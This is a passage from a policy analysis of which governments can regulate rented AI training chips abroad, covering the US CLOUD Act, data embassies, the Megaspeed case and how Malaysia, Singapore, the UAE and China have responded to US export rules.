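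The US CLOUD Act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another legal order. A foreign company may also be subject to US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States.

The act also lets the United States reduce conflicts with other countries' laws by making agreements that allow each government to request data directly from the other's providers. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country with such an agreement and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. Without an agreement, a provider has less protection when an order conflicts with foreign law. EU law, for example, does not treat a foreign court's order as sufficient reason to transfer personal data unless an international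 agreement supports it.

If Microsoft operated the 2,000 B200s in Malaysia, prosecutors with a warrant could demand the Chinese customer's stored files, possibly including the trained model. If the customer had encrypted the files and kept the key, Microsoft might have nothing readable to hand over. The act would not let the government stop the training run or collect a list of every Chinese customer. Congress would need to place new duties on American operators to make either possible.

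The wording of such a law also matters. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court would not assume that Congress had meant an older statute to apply abroad, so Congress had to say so explicitly. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would also have to negotiate with host countries before using operators to regulate computing power there.

### Data embassies

Some host states have given up part of their authority over data held on their territory. After cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia wanted copies of its essential government records outside the country, and in June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them in a data centre there. Euronews (2019) reports that the premises are "inviolable", so Luxembourg's police and other officials may not enter them or access the data without Estonia's approval. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021, according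 to Mondaq's *Data Embassies*.

The ground under an ordinary embassy is still the host state's territory, though the host has agreed not to enter or interfere. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, therefore overstated the legal position when he told Euronews that the country's data embassy is "our territory, our jurisdiction".

Saudi Arabia proposed to offer this kind of arrangement to companies as well as governments. Its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would create three types of hub, which CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes as follows:

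| Type | Who would run it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's |
| Extended hub | A company acting as operator | The guest country's |
| Virtual hub | An approved Saudi company, for its customers | A designated foreign state's, where the customers are domiciled |

In a virtual hub, foreign courts could issue binding orders about customers' data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. Saudi Arabia would keep the right to intervene to protect its national security.

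Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, so it has no legal force. Mondaq's July 2026 overview finds that no state has a comprehensive law on data embassies.

If the draft became law, the Chinese company could rent its 2,000 B200s in a virtual hub governed by Chinese law. A Chinese court could then order access to the company's data stored in Saudi Arabia. But Saudi Arabia cannot waive American export rules, so the operator would still need a US licence for a restricted customer of that size. Computer Weekly reports that analysts had expected the law to help the kingdom obtain export-controlled chips. Before the law was enacted, however, Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 chips to the Saudi state investment fund.

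A data embassy works for backup records but could be risky for a large training cluster, because the host state gives up its main advantage, the ability to send inspectors. If the guest state regulates AI carefully, its own inspectors can take over. If it doesn't, the host would have a cluster on its territory that nobody supervises, and might have to invoke national security to find out what the cluster was being used for.

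### Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Malaysia introduced its permit rule for American AI chips in July 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was using them there to train language models. In *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, Wong quotes the trade ministry as saying that it "will not tolerate the misuse of its jurisdiction for illicit trading activities", and describes the permits as covering chips that enter the country as well as those that leave. According to The Straits Times, Malaysia's digital minister has since described the rule more narrowly, as governing export, transit and transshipment. Under either description, the rule does not restrict who may use a chip remotely.

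Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, made the same distinction on 12 November 2026, when reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

Malaysia's position changed quickly after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that, in response, Malaysia's investment agency told data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. Malaysia thus applied the American list in its data centres without passing a new law.

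Johari presents compliance with the November 2026 rule as a condition of buying American chips, saying in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that operators who want them "have to comply with the US rules and regulations". He also wants the United States to check buyers itself. The Straits Times cites a worst-case estimate from the bank CIMB that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

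Singapore distinguishes between enforcing American law and helping American officials enforce it. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. But he offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. Singapore had already allowed such a check in June 2025, when BIS officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. Such consent solves the main problem with American enforcement abroad, at least for the sites that Singapore lets officials visit.

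According to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Lawrence Wong says the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy their chips. For chips used elsewhere, it mostly has invoices and shipping declarations, which it needs evidence from abroad to check. Singapore's investigators asked the American server maker Supermicro for information about Megaspeed's transactions but received very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

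The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule puts Singaporean companies at a disadvantage. The telecoms company Singtel needs a licence to import more chips but expects little immediate effect, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel's AI platform mainly serves public agencies and researchers in Singapore, and two thirds of the planned capacity is already installed.

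The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated the conditions of its chip supply with the United States in advance. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement that gave both governments security assurances. In May 2025 the two countries announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE gave up some freedom to choose its partners, but gained a more predictable supply of chips than Malaysia has.

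### China's objection and the American reply

China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for a state's attempts to apply its law to foreigners abroad. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained that the United States was interfering in trade between China and other countries.

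BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, but not to use it in ways that threaten US national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. On this view, the technology comes with conditions, and buyers who dislike them can buy other technology. Johari's remarks show that at least one host government accepts this reasoning.

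The American reply is convincing for new shipments, but China's objection is stronger when the United States adds a condition to chips an operator already owns. The operator never agreed to that condition but may have to accept it to keep buying from Nvidia, which is why China calls the policy coercion.

China has itself sought to impose a supplier's conditions on products abroad. Under the rare-earth limits it announced in October 2025 and later suspended, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.

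The Chinese commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, but Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) mentions no specific ones. Besides restricting rare earths again, the ministry could use rules from 2021 that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. Chinese companies can sue anyone who defies such a ban for their losses. If the ministry applied those rules here, the Singaporean operator could be penalised by the United States for serving its Chinese customer or sued in China for dropping it. The lawsuit would matter much more if the operator had assets in China.

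### China's limits on sending data abroad

China can also regulate the rental through the training data. Under rules that its internet regulator relaxed in March 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment before it exports any of the following:

- "important data", meaning data whose misuse could harm national security or the economy;
- the personal information of more than a million people within a year;
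- sensitive personal information, such as medical or financial records, about more than 10,000 people within a year.

China's data-export rules apply to hard drives as well as network transfers. The engineers who carried 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and videos to Malaysia in 2025 may therefore have needed the Chinese government's approval, depending on what the files contained. A company that trains on public web pages or data collected outside China is less likely to need approval than one that trains on its Chinese users' messages.

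China's Data Security Law of 2021 also prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If American investigators asked the Chinese customer for training logs kept in Shanghai, the customer could not lawfully send them without the Chinese government's permission. Malaysian investigators could still seize any copies held in the data centre in Malaysia, so an investigation might depend on which logs the engineers had left on the rented machines.

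### When overlapping claims help

Overlapping claims strengthen control when governments have compatible aims and each has evidence that the others lack. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore has the shipping declarations, Malaysia has customs records and access to the buildings, and the United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and Supermicro. Investigators could combine these records to follow a server from the factory to its final user.

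The governments were slow to do so. On 12 November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the 2025 investigation, according to The Straits Times. The next day, Malaysia's prime minister said that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent a formal request about Megaspeed. When several governments each have partial authority over a case, each can easily leave it to the others.

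Suppliers sometimes add their own conditions. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, just under the 50% in BIS's new reading of its 2023 headquarters test. Such a limit is easy to apply in several countries because it is part of the supplier's terms, but only Nvidia and its partners can easily check whether the partners comply.

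Too many requirements can drive operators away from American chips. An adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive. In *China’s Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, Lee argues that most governments in the region want to avoid choosing permanently between Washington and Beijing, and expects the developing countries to find Chinese offers hard to resist, even where American technology is better. Google sponsored Lee's research and sells competing services, so it has an interest in that warning.

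An operator's incentive to switch to Chinese chips depends on its customers. Singtel can apply for a licence and continue much as before. DayOne gets most of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, so losing permission to serve that customer could threaten the business. But Chinese chips are scarce, and using them may not free an operator from American rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or produce them.

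In the short term, customers without Chinese links are more likely to switch to American operators, which need no licence to import chips into the five listed countries. That would bring more foreign data centres under US jurisdiction through their operators and leave host states with less computing power run by their own companies.

### What agreements between governments would change

An agreement could assign each task to the government best placed to do it. For the Malaysian rental, Malaysia could inspect the site and keep a register of imported chips, Singapore could obtain the operator's customer records, and the United States could supply Nvidia's sales data. The operator could send all three governments the same report on its large customers.

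The agreement would matter most for chips already installed, over which American authority is weakest. Because the chips are on its territory, Malaysia could use its own law to prohibit operators from renting them to restricted customers. The governments would need to agree on which customers to restrict, but the rule would no longer depend on whether a change of customer counts as an export.

Malaysia has good reasons not to volunteer to write US conditions on operators into its own law. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved about RM60 billion of investment from American investors and about RM38 billion from Chinese investors. Johari can tell Beijing that operators have to obey the United States if they want its chips. He would find it harder to defend a Malaysian law with the same effect, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as a guaranteed supply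 of chips.

Such agreements can also take years. The United Kingdom's agreement under the CLOUD Act took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, four and six years after Congress passed the act, although both countries are close American allies. An agreement between Malaysia, Singapore and the United States would not bind China, which could forbid its companies to cooperate. Operators could still receive contradictory orders unless Washington and Beijing agreed on which rentals are acceptable.
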